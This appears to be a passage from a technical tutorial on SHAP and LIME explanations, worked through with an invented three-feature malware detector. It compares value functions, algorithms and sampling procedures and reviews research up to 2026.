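Lundberg and Lee's original definition also has defenders. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that assuming that features are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to handle correlated features and report that this approximates the true Shapley values more accurately.

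"True" here means conditional. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models and found interventional SHAP more accurate. They defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, which is what interventional SHAP gives for a linear model. Each group measured accuracy against its own definition, so neither set of experiments can show which definition to use.

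Frye and colleagues make the stronger argument that interventional SHAP bases its explanations partly on the model's outputs for implausible combinations of features. The model learns from realistic examples, so nothing in its training controls those outputs. To explain how a handwritten digit was classified, for example, interventional SHAP pastes some of the image's pixels onto other digits and runs the classifier on the resulting images.

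Frye and colleagues compared interventional and conditional SHAP on artificial data with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the cases, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, and in the remaining 1 per cent the first five features followed the opposite value. An anomaly detector separated the two groups perfectly. They counted an explanation as wrong if the first five features did not receive the five largest attributions. Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the anomalies at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. They judged explanations by how the data arose, not by how the detector computes its score, which favours conditional SHAP. But interventional SHAP also failed because it mixed features from different cases, which created new anomalies.

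Interventional SHAP can also miss a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then adjusted it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, presumably by inferring sex from other features. Interventional SHAP's attribution to sex over the whole dataset fell to zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor who relied on interventional SHAP could have concluded that the adjustment had removed the bias.

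The detector that ignores packing is a similar case, but there the interventional answer has a practical use. Suppose an attacker unpacks the file but keeps the start-up key and the signature. The original detector's score drops from 2 to −1 and the alert disappears, while the detector that ignores packing still gives the file 2 points. The background data contained no such file, but an attacker can create one. Attackers change single features to avoid detection, so security teams have more reason than most users to care about combinations that have not occurred yet.

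### Matching the rule to the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. They call interventional SHAP true to the model because it credits only features that the model uses, and conditional SHAP true to the data because it spreads credit across features that carry the same information.

Chen and colleagues' example for the first kind of question is a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was expected because the model's log-odds were a weighted sum of the features. In such a model, the interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average.

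The second example is a search for genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random, and simulated a response that depended on those 40. They then fitted a type of model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP, because it also assigned credit to genes that the model didn't use. However, interventional SHAP did about as well when they fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

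Kumar and colleagues reject both versions as general measures of importance. Conditional SHAP requires a model of how all the features are related, which may be harder to build than the classifier. Interventional SHAP relies on inputs that the classifier never learned to handle. They cite an attack that exploits this weakness with models that discriminate illegally on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

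Random and conditional replacements for missing words can both mislead when explaining a text classifier. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a classifier that judged the film review "plot is fun but confusing" to be negative. Both kinds of replacement often gave misleading ranks to "plot" and "but". Some plausible substitutes for "plot", such as "script", pushed the classifier further towards a negative verdict than "plot" did, so "plot" seemed to count against that verdict. Lu suggests favouring replacements that carry no information about the class. Language researchers supplied candidates for the standard ranking, and Lu chose among them using tests on the classifier, so the standard is not an independent ground truth.

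Conditional SHAP has recently become faster to compute. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) predict the model's output for each coalition from the known features alone. They use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables, which can make these predictions for a new table without further training. On a dataset with eight features, their method took four minutes, compared with about twelve hours for the previous best method, and was slightly more accurate. The times are not strictly comparable, because the new method ran on a graphics processor and the old one on an ordinary processor.

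The calculation took three days with only 14 features, which form 16,384 coalitions. The tree-based methods were slightly more accurate on this dataset but took up to 35 days. A full conditional calculation is still infeasible for a malware detector with the 2,568 features of EMBER2024. Anyone who reports conditional SHAP values for such a detector has either grouped the features or accepted a rough approximation.

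### The output and the players

The value function also depends on which output f stands for. A detector can report log-odds, a probability or a yes/no verdict, and each defines a different game. Interventional SHAP with the four kinds of background file gives these results:

| Output explained | Base value | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
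| Probability | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Verdict (1 = flagged) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.04 |

The start-up key and the signature have equal and opposite effects on the log-odds. For the verdict, the key's positive attribution is five times as large as the signature's negative one. A signature changes the verdict only for packed files with no start-up key, and the background data contains no such files. Conditional SHAP would give the signature an attribution of exactly zero here.

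*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) measures how often SHAP values for log-odds, probability and the yes/no decision disagree in a simple model with two independent features, using a million simulated inputs for each of several settings. In one setting where the inputs varied moderately, the SHAP values for log-odds and probability differed in sign for 10.7 per cent of the inputs and disagreed about the most important feature for 5.5 per cent. Between log-odds and the yes/no decision, these figures were 23.9 and 10.8 per cent. The disagreement between log-odds and probability almost vanished when the inputs varied little, because the probability curve is nearly straight over a short range.

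One cause of the sign changes is uncertainty. If both features have their average values, neither changes the log-odds, so their log-odds attributions are zero. But where the average log-odds is positive, uncertainty about a feature lowers the average probability, because the probability curve flattens near 1 and unfavourable values lower the probability more than favourable ones raise it. Learning that a feature is average removes this uncertainty, so its probability attribution is positive. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people act on. For a security alert, that is probably the verdict, although its attributions can jump when a tiny change moves a file across the threshold. Explaining the log-odds avoids this jump and also shows how far the file is from the threshold.

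Conditional SHAP can give credit to features that the model doesn't use, so someone must decide which features to include as players. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index as a fifth player, it received credit although it was not in the model, and the other features received relatively less. They suggest using this to detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive attribute through its correlates. An auditor using this method would have to include the sensitive attribute as a player.

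Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the credit given to all the others. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average zero and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Each gets half the credit. If C, a copy of B, is added as a feature, conditional SHAP gives two-thirds of the credit to A and one-sixth each to B and C. Together, B and C now get a third of the credit, less than the half B got alone, only because the same information appears twice.

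Treating related features as a single player avoids some of these problems. Aas and colleagues propose reporting a combined attribution for each group of correlated features. For the detector's file, packing and the start-up key together get 1.5 under both interventional SHAP (1.0 + 0.5) and conditional SHAP (0.75 + 0.75). The two versions differ only in how they divide credit within the pair. The background data cannot help settle that division because the two features never occur apart.

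### Redundant features in malware detectors

Mohseni and colleagues applied these arguments to Windows malware in September 2026. Features extracted from the same program are bound to be related. Packing a program, for example, changes its byte frequencies, entropy (a measure of how random its bytes look) and readable strings at the same time. They state the consequences as four lemmas, one on interventional SHAP and three on conditional SHAP.

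Whenever groups of features are statistically dependent, interventional SHAP evaluates the detector on combinations that do not follow the distribution of real files. These combinations matter when the detector contains interactions between features, as detectors made of decision trees usually do. They do no harm if the detector only adds up a separate effect for each feature, because each feature's interventional attribution then depends only on that feature's own distribution.

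The second lemma is about how redundant features dilute credit. Suppose m features all encode the same hidden factor exactly, and the detector uses only one of them. Whichever is added first reveals the factor, and the others add nothing. Each comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit, even those the detector doesn't use. In the detector 3x₂ − x₃, the start-up key would get 1.5 if it and the signature were the only players. With packing as a perfect proxy, the key gets 0.75. With a second perfect proxy it gets 0.5, so the detector's most important feature looks no more influential than the signature, even though the detector hasn't changed.

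An unused feature can get credit without being an exact copy of a used one. By the third lemma, if a detector uses B but not R, and these are the only players, the attribution of R is half the difference between the average output for files with the given value of R and the overall average. By the fourth lemma, the sign of this difference can change with the data. Suppose the detector is 3x₂ − x₃ and half of all files write a start-up key. Packing gets an attribution of +0.375 if three-quarters of packed files write one, and −0.375 if only a quarter do. A change in the collection of files can therefore make packing go from looking suspicious to looking reassuring, even though the detector doesn't use it.

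Mohseni and colleagues checked whether real features are related by measuring correlations in two datasets, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. Byte frequencies, entropy and strings formed a correlated cluster in both. For EMBER-2024, they instead measured how much more information two groups of features give about the prediction together than separately. The largest values were about 0.2 bits, among groups that describe a file's structure and signature. This is weaker evidence for the first lemma than they suggest, because independent features can also be informative only in combination, just as it takes both of two independent coin tosses to tell whether they match.

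The main experiment added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018 and measured how much attribution the originals lost in detectors built with LightGBM and XGBoost, two programs for gradient-boosted trees. The lemma predicts a loss of 50 per cent when each of 20 features is copied once. In the LightGBM detector, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5 per cent, while the copies received 2.262. The detector's accuracy did not change.

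This result probably does not confirm the lemma, despite appearing to match it precisely. The lemma is about a fixed detector that ignores the copies. Mohseni and colleagues describe their detectors as fixed and do not mention refitting them, but they explain the results by how many copies enter the trees' splits and by how XGBoost breaks ties between identical features. Copies can enter splits only if they were in the data used to build the trees. Also, as Kumar and colleagues note, TreeSHAP cannot give credit to features that are absent from the trees. The detectors were therefore almost certainly refitted with the copies and used some of them.

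The results with more copies support this reading. According to the lemma, the original feature should lose 99 per cent of its credit when there are 100 copies, but the losses in LightGBM levelled off at 40 to 50 per cent. Across the first 100 settings, the average loss was 44.6 per cent for LightGBM and 37.9 per cent for XGBoost. XGBoost's losses varied widely, so its median was only 28.9 per cent. Some groups of features lost more than 80 per cent, and a few gained credit. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that LightGBM uses only about two of the identical features, however many there are. That would explain the plateau, but it concerns how a learning program shares splits among copies rather than how conditional SHAP treats a fixed detector. A program that chose at random between two identical features would also move about half the credit.

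The lemma is proved without the experiment, but the experiment shows a problem that also applies to interventional SHAP. When a detector has learned from redundant features, its structure may divide credit among them, and the division can depend on accidents of training. A small attribution for one measure of entropy is therefore poor evidence that the detector ignores entropy. The sum of the attributions for all the features that reflect packing is a better indication, though these features may still share credit with features outside the group.

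### What to state with the numbers

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a limited diagnostic that requires an explicitly stated data distribution and checks by people who know the field. A reader also needs to know the output being explained and its scale, the base value, and the players, including any groups and any features the model does not use. Because "SHAP" can refer to either interventional or conditional averages, the reader needs to know which the value function uses and how any conditional averages were estimated.

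The analyst should report where the background files came from, when they were collected, what share of them was malicious, and whether the software drew whole files or single features. An analyst who used a reference input instead should report its values and the reason for choosing them. Listing the features that are strongly correlated in the background data also helps, because the division of credit among them is what is most likely to change under another rule for leaving features out.

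For the invented detector, an adequate statement would be: "These are interventional SHAP values for the log-odds score, with three features as players and whole files drawn from a background in which half the files are signed and packing always occurs with a start-up key. The base value is 1, and the SHAP values are +1.0 for packed, +0.5 for the start-up key and −0.5 for signed. The background contains no files that would show the effects of packing and the start-up key separately."

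## Computing SHAP values

The three-feature detector has eight coalitions, few enough to score by hand. Each added feature doubles the number, so a detector with the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 has 2^2568 coalitions, a number with 774 digits. Interventional SHAP scores each coalition by running the model once for every background file. With ten features and 200 background files, an exact calculation for one file takes about 204,000 predictions. Practical algorithms either use the model's structure to avoid listing the coalitions or score only a sample of them, which introduces some error.

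### Which models allow a shortcut

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to compute SHAP values for different combinations of model, value function and data distribution. For linear models, single decision trees and sums of trees, an algorithm can compute reference-input and interventional SHAP values in polynomial time. Conditional SHAP for the same models is NP-hard when the distribution is an ordinary dataset, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

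The difficulty of computing SHAP values also depends on which output is being explained. A boosted-tree detector's log-odds score is a sum of trees, so its interventional SHAP values are tractable. The detector's yes/no verdict is not a sum, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that explaining the verdict of a tree ensemble is NP-hard even with a single reference input. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people act on, which is computationally harder when that output is the verdict.

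Computing SHAP values for neural networks is hard under all three value functions. To find out why, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. For these networks, the computation takes polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer is bounded, but it remains hard if only the number of layers is bounded. The paper also showed that, with enough parallel processors, the time for trees and linear models grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

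These are worst-case results, and exact values can be easy to compute for particular networks. The invented detector, for example, is a neural network whose values took a few lines of arithmetic. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses tools for proving properties of networks to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each SHAP value, which tighten until they meet at the exact value. This extends exact computation to more features than before, though the search space is still exponential. Exact methods also exist for some less common models, including Gaussian processes and certain graph networks, according to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026). For all other models, the analyst has to estimate the values by sampling.

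### Permutation sampling

The simplest sampling method averages each feature's marginal contribution over a random sample of the orders of arrival instead of all of them. The Python library shap, which Lundberg began and most practitioners use, goes through each sampled order forwards and then in reverse. For the detector's file and the all-zero reference, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives credits of (1, 2, −1) and the reverse order gives (3, 0, −1), which average to the exact answer, (2, 1, −1). SHAP's documentation notes that one double pass is exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. This is because each feature in an interacting pair arrives after the other in one of the two directions, so each gets half of the joint effect.

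The shortcut gives wrong values for larger interactions. If a model multiplies three yes/no features that all equal 1, the forward pass credits the full output of 1 to the last feature, and the reverse pass credits it to the first. Averaging the two passes gives the features 1/2, 0 and 1/2, instead of 1/3 each. Another random order would put a different feature in the middle, so the values vary between runs.

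Checking the sum of the attributions does not reveal sampling error, because the credits in each pass always add up to the full difference between the score and the base value, however inaccurate the individual credits are. Unused features don't reveal it either, because adding one never changes the score, so it gets exactly zero in every pass. In an older variant that estimates each feature's attribution from a separate sample, the attributions can fail to add up to that difference.

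A double pass scores about two coalitions per feature, and shap's older interface makes ten double passes by default. Explaining a file with 2,568 features using 100 background files therefore takes about 5.1 million predictions, less any the library skips because a feature has the same value in the file and the background. Permutation sampling is a good choice for a model of unknown type with up to a few hundred features, especially when the analyst wants unused features to get exactly zero.

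### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP gets the same values from a regression. It looks for the additive model g that best fits the scores of all coalitions, where "best" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients are the Shapley values if a coalition of s features out of M has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M,s) · s · (M − s)),

where C(M,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but with weights that its designers chose by judgement.

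The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and g must match their scores exactly. Therefore, φ₀ must equal the score of the empty coalition, and φ₀ plus all the attributions must equal the model's output for the file. Software imposes these two constraints directly and fits the regression to the remaining coalitions.

With three features, a one-feature coalition has the weight 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 and a two-feature coalition has 2/(3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3, so all six count equally. With the all-zero reference, φ₀ is 0 and the attributions must add up to 2. The coalition of packing alone scores 1, which asks for φ₁ = 1. The coalition of the other two features scores −1, which asks for φ₂ + φ₃ = −1 and so, given the total of 2, for φ₁ = 3. The least-squares compromise between 1 and 3 is 2. In the same way, the start-up key gets the average of 0 and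 2, which is 1. Both equations for the signature ask for −1. The results already add up to 2, so the regression returns (2, 1, −1):

| Known features | Actual score | Fitted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The fit is wrong for the four of the six coalitions that include packing or the start-up key but not both. The exact Shapley values are the coefficients of the best additive approximation.

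With more features, the weights favour very small and very large coalitions. For ten features, there are 1,022 coalitions to fit, and the 20 with only one feature present or only one missing carry 39 per cent of the total weight. Kernel SHAP therefore usually includes these coalitions first and samples from the rest.

Estimating attributions from a sample can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose the detector had no term for signatures, so that the correct attributions were (2, 1, 0), and the sample contained only x₁ alone, x₂ alone, and x₁ with x₃. The regression would return (1, 1, 1), which has the correct total of 3 but gives the unused signature as much credit as packing.

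Pairing every sampled coalition with its complement (all the other features) corrects the error in this example. Adding the coalition {x₂, x₃} completes the pairs, and the regression then returns (2, 1, 0). Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) showed in *Shapley Values* that paired Kernel SHAP is exact whenever interactions involve at most two features, and more accurate than the unpaired version in general.

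By default, shap uses 2M + 2,048 coalitions for M features, according to its documentation. For 2,568 features this is 7,184. The coalitions with exactly one feature present or one missing account for 5,136 of them, which leaves 2,048 to represent all the others. With 100 background files, this still takes about 718,000 predictions.

The second default can be more misleading. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, Kernel SHAP selects ten features and sets the attributions of all the others to zero. The attributions must still add up to the same total, so the ten selected features receive the credit that the others should have had. A zero may therefore mean only that a feature missed the top ten. Users who need attributions for every feature have to change the `l1_reg` setting. The latest full release, 0.52.0, came out in May 2026, and SHAP's notes on the 0.53.0 release candidate mention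 no change to either default.

Kernel SHAP suits models that the analyst can only query. With few features, it does not need to sample coalitions. The R package kernelshap evaluates every coalition by default for up to eight features, and its developers advise against doing so for more than ten. ModelOriented (2025), which publishes the package, corrected an error in its kernel weights in July 2025, after which exact Kernel SHAP and exact permutation SHAP gave identical results. The differences had typically been very small, but running both algorithms on a small problem is a quick way to check for such errors.

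### Linear models

If the score is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the interventional SHAP values can be computed without sampling as φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). This takes one multiplication per feature. For logistic regression, these values explain the log-odds, not the probability.

For example, a detector might score files as 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, with each feature equal to 1 in half the background files and 0 in the rest. The file (1,1,1) then gets attributions of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Adding the base value, which is the average background score of 1, gives 2, the detector's score for the file. Lundberg and Lee give the base value as the intercept b, which is 0 here and would make the total 1. Their formula is correct only if the weighted feature averages sum to zero, as they do when every feature is centred on zero. With this algorithm, a total that differs from the prediction is a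 sign that the base value is wrong or that attributions for log-odds have been compared with a probability.

### TreeSHAP

For a detector made of decision trees, TreeSHAP is usually the right algorithm. It has two forms, which compute different things.

The path-dependent form needs no background data. To score a coalition, it sends the file down each tree. If a split uses a feature in the coalition, it follows the file's own branch; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training files that went each way. The algorithm tracks all coalitions at once as it descends, so it doesn't repeat this for each one. Sarpong and Commey report that the running time is proportional to TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. A thousand trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six take a few million steps, whether the detector has 20 features or 2,568.

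The path-dependent form approximates conditional SHAP, but the approximation depends on how the tree happens to be arranged. Suppose a detector gives 2 points to files that are packed and write a start-up key, and 0 to all others. Of its ten training files, four have both features, four have neither, one is only packed and one only has the key. A tree can test either feature first without changing any prediction:

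| Calculation for a file with both features | Packed | Start-up key |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests packing first | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests the key first | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two features play identical roles in the detector and in the data, yet the one the tree tests first gets three times as much credit. In the first tree, knowing that a file is packed changes the odds used at the later split on the key, but knowing that it has a key doesn't affect the earlier split on packing, where the algorithm still uses the share of packed files among all files. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) acknowledges that equivalent trees can receive different explanations, but notes that the path-dependent form is the most widely used because it is fast.

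Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact interventional SHAP values for the background it receives by working out every tree's Shapley values for each background file. Its running time therefore grows with the number of background files multiplied by the number of files to explain. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) estimates that shap would need several days to explain the test set of a fraud-detection dataset with the whole training set as background, even with shallow trees. Its predecessor, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), describes an algorithm that processes the background once and reuses the result, so the running time grows with the sum of the two file counts instead of their product.

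According to SHAP's documentation, the default setting in shap, "auto", uses the interventional form if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent form otherwise. Two analysts with the same detector can therefore get different attributions if one of them leaves out the optional background data. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background files, but *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* reports that the library uses at most 100. Since version 0.52.0, the library has logged a message when it cuts a larger background down, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

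The interventional form is the better choice when suitable background files are available, and it also allows attributions for the probability. The path-dependent form is reasonable for a quick look at many files, provided the analyst doesn't rely much on how it divides credit among correlated features. Both forms always give the same attributions for the same inputs, and they give exactly zero to features that appear in no tree. The library checks that the sums of the attributions match the log-odds, and a failed check indicates a bug or mismatched data. The library also offers a faster approximation that considers only one order of features, but it loses the consistency property and gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

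Exact SHAP values are exact only for the chosen background. In the example where half the files are packed with a start-up key and half have neither, packing has a SHAP value of 2 relative to half of the background files and 0 relative to the others. With 100 background files drawn at random, the 95 per cent interval for its average runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Drawing more background files narrows this interval, but doing more computation on the same files does not.

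Most recent work on TreeSHAP is about speed. In 17 of 18 tests on a graphics processor, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) was faster than the *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* code now in XGBoost. When both used the same numerical budget, *QuadraSHAP* was about five times as fast on average. Both compute path-dependent values, so their results still depend on the order of splits.

Neural networks have no equally general exact shortcut. Deep SHAP, a faster approximation for them, builds on DeepLIFT.

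### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

When a model can only be queried, newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of predictions. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents Regression MSR, which fits boosted trees to the scores of the sampled coalitions and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remaining errors by sampling and adds them to the trees' values, as the additivity axiom allows. If the trees fit well, the errors are small, and sampling them adds little noise.

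In tests on eight datasets, the method's squared error was, at best, 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6 to 7 times lower than that of Kernel SHAP, and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, an improved Kernel SHAP that samples coalitions with different probabilities. The typical distance from the true attribution was therefore roughly 3.3, 2.5 and 1.8 times smaller. With few samples, the method does worse than Kernel SHAP because the trees have too little data to learn from.

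In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why pairing each sampled coalition with its complement works so well. They split the value function into an odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2, where Sᶜ is the complement of S. The even part has no effect on Shapley values. A feature changes it by opposite amounts when joining S and when joining the coalition of all other features outside S, and the Shapley formula weights these changes equally, so they cancel. Paired sampling separates the two parts, so the even part no longer disturbs the estimates.

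Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It uses boosted trees to find the most important interactions and then runs a regression on those. With about 100 scored coalitions per feature, the mean squared errors on the three tasks with the most features other than a second 60-feature one were:

| Estimator | 60 features | 79 features | 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00013 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
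| Leverage SHAP | 0.000026 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 0.0000097 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000016 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the lowest error on the four of the eight tasks with more than 30 features, and other methods did better on the rest. None of the tasks had nearly as many features as a real malware detector. At 100 coalitions per feature, EMBER2024's 2,568 features would require 256,800 coalitions per file, about 36 times shap's default.

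Pairing does not always improve other estimators. *Adalina* (2026) derives the condition under which it helps a related family of methods and shows that it can make their estimates worse when the condition fails. The case for pairing is stronger with Kernel SHAP. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that the paired version gives the same answer as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features, without fitting those terms.

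### Choosing the number of samples

The number of coalitions needed depends on the model, because the error depends on how strongly the features interact. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, propose stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimates is below a small share, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the largest and smallest attribution. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. After a short trial, one can therefore forecast how many samples the full run will need.

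The R packages kernelshap and *shapr* (2025) automate rules of this kind, and the latter extends the rule to many predictions by taking a median across them. shap's Kernel SHAP has no option for standard errors or early stopping, so its users have to repeat the calculation themselves. A workable procedure for a model without an exact algorithm is:

1. Fix the background files, the output and the players, and keep them the same throughout. For Kernel SHAP, turn off the selection of ten features.
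2. Run the estimator ten times with different random seeds, starting with at least ten coalitions per feature. For each feature, calculate the average and the standard deviation across runs. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives the standard error of the average.
3. Divide the largest standard error by the gap between the highest and lowest attribution. If the result r exceeds 0.01, multiply the total number of coalitions by (r/0.01)² and run again.
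4. Double the number of coalitions per run and check that the averages stay put. Kernel SHAP's estimates are slightly biased in small samples, and averaging many short runs does not remove the bias.
5. If the order of two features matters, calculate their difference in each run. Treat them as tied if the 95 per cent interval for the average difference includes zero.
6. Repeat the calculation with a fresh draw of background files, and report that variation separately.

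Suppose ten runs of 2,000 coalitions each give the start-up key an average attribution of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs. The standard error of the average is 0.019, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.54. If the attributions range from −0.5 to 1.0, the target standard error is 1 per cent of 1.5, or 0.015. If no other feature is noisier, reaching that target takes about 32,000 coalitions in total instead of 20,000.

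With Kernel SHAP, an analyst can also add a column of random values that the model never receives. Its correct interventional attribution is zero, so any other value is error, and attributions of a similar size for real features are not worth interpreting. This check does not work for conditional SHAP if the added column is correlated with real features. Conditional SHAP also has a second source of error, because the score of each coalition is an estimate. Olsen and Christensen used datasets small enough to score every coalition so that they could study this error separately. Repeating the coalition sampling with the same estimated scores does not measure this error, so the resulting intervals are too narrow.

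## Explaining a prediction with LIME

LIME, like Kernel SHAP, uses the classifier to score altered copies of an input and fits a weighted linear model to the scores. But LIME gives the most weight to the copies that most resemble the input, so its attributions describe how the classifier behaves near that input.

### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of an email. A row of ones, with one entry per part, represents the complete input.
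2. Switch off parts at random, which produces new rows of zeros and ones. The software makes 5,000 rows by default.
3. Turn each row back into an input and query the model.
4. Weight each altered copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K non-zero weights to the model's outputs. These weights are the attributions.

In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME looks for the explanation model g that minimises

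L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is the row of zeros and ones used to make each copy. The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more. The weight π(z), known as the kernel, is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x. The kernel width σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

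Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the 2016 version chose them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then refitted their weights. According to its documentation, the LIME package instead adds parts one at a time by default if K is at most six. Otherwise, it fits all the parts together and keeps those with the largest weights. K is 10 by default, and the final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks all weights slightly towards zero.

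### Text, images and tables

For text, the parts are the distinct words of the document, and switching one off deletes every occurrence of it. If the classifier depends on word order, users can treat each word position as a separate part. For images, the parts are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and the 2016 version turned a switched-off patch grey. The user also chooses how to segment the image, which determines the parts to be explained.

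Tables need more preparation, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail. By default, the software divides each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each of these features and draws a value from a bell curve fitted to that bin. A part is on if the copy's value falls into the same bin as the original's. For categorical features, the software draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data. It draws every feature separately, so the copies lose all correlations between features and include the same kinds of unrealistic file as interventional SHAP.

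For tabular data, switching a feature "off" in LIME means giving it any value or bin other than the input's own. If a file is unsigned, switching off the signature feature means adding a signature. The invented detector deducts a point for a signature, so LIME gives "unsigned" an attribution of +1. SHAP with the all-zero reference gives it an attribution of 0.

In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the LIME package's code, the default kernel for tabular data has width w = 0.75√d for d features. A version of the input with k features switched off gets the weight exp(−k/(2w²)), so each feature switched off multiplies the weight by the same factor, r = exp(−1/(2w²)).

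### The malware detector at different kernel widths

Suppose each of the detector's three features equals 1 in half of the training files. LIME's sampler then draws all eight possible files equally often, so we can compute the attributions for the file (1,1,1) using each file once. To keep the arithmetic simple, we keep all three features in the fit and omit the ridge penalty. The file (1,1,1) has weight 1, the three files with one feature off have weight r, the three with two off have weight r², and the all-zero file has weight r³.

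With these weights, each feature is on in a share q = 1/(1 + r) of the total weight, independently of the other two. The detector's score for these files is 2x₁x₂ + x₁ − x₃, in which only the product x₁x₂ is not already linear. Its best linear approximation is qx₁ + qx₂ − q². The attributions are therefore (1 + 2q, 2q, −1), and the constant φ₀ is −2q²:

| Kernel width | r | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed | Constant | Fitted score (actual: 2) | R² |
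|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (equal weights) | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.74 | 2.15 | 1.15 | −1 | −0.66 | 1.64 | 0.88 |
| 0.71 | 0.37 | 2.46 | 1.46 | −1 | −1.07 | 1.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 2.76 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.55 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| Approaching zero | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

R² is the share of the weighted variation in the detector's scores that the linear model reproduces. The third row uses the kernel from *gaussian_kernel* in localModel, an R package that implements LIME. Two analysts who use different packages can therefore get different attributions for the same file.

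With a very narrow kernel, each feature's attribution is how much the score drops when that feature alone is removed. Removing the start-up key, for example, lowers the file's score from 2 to 0, so the key gets 2. The other detector from earlier, with the score 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, gets (2, 1, −1) at every width, because a linear model fits it perfectly. The two detectors therefore get different attributions from LIME with a narrow kernel, although their Shapley values are identical.

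Equal weights give the Shapley values here only because the detector's one interaction involves two features. If a model multiplies three yes/no features that all equal 1, equal weights give each feature 1/4 instead of its Shapley value of 1/3.

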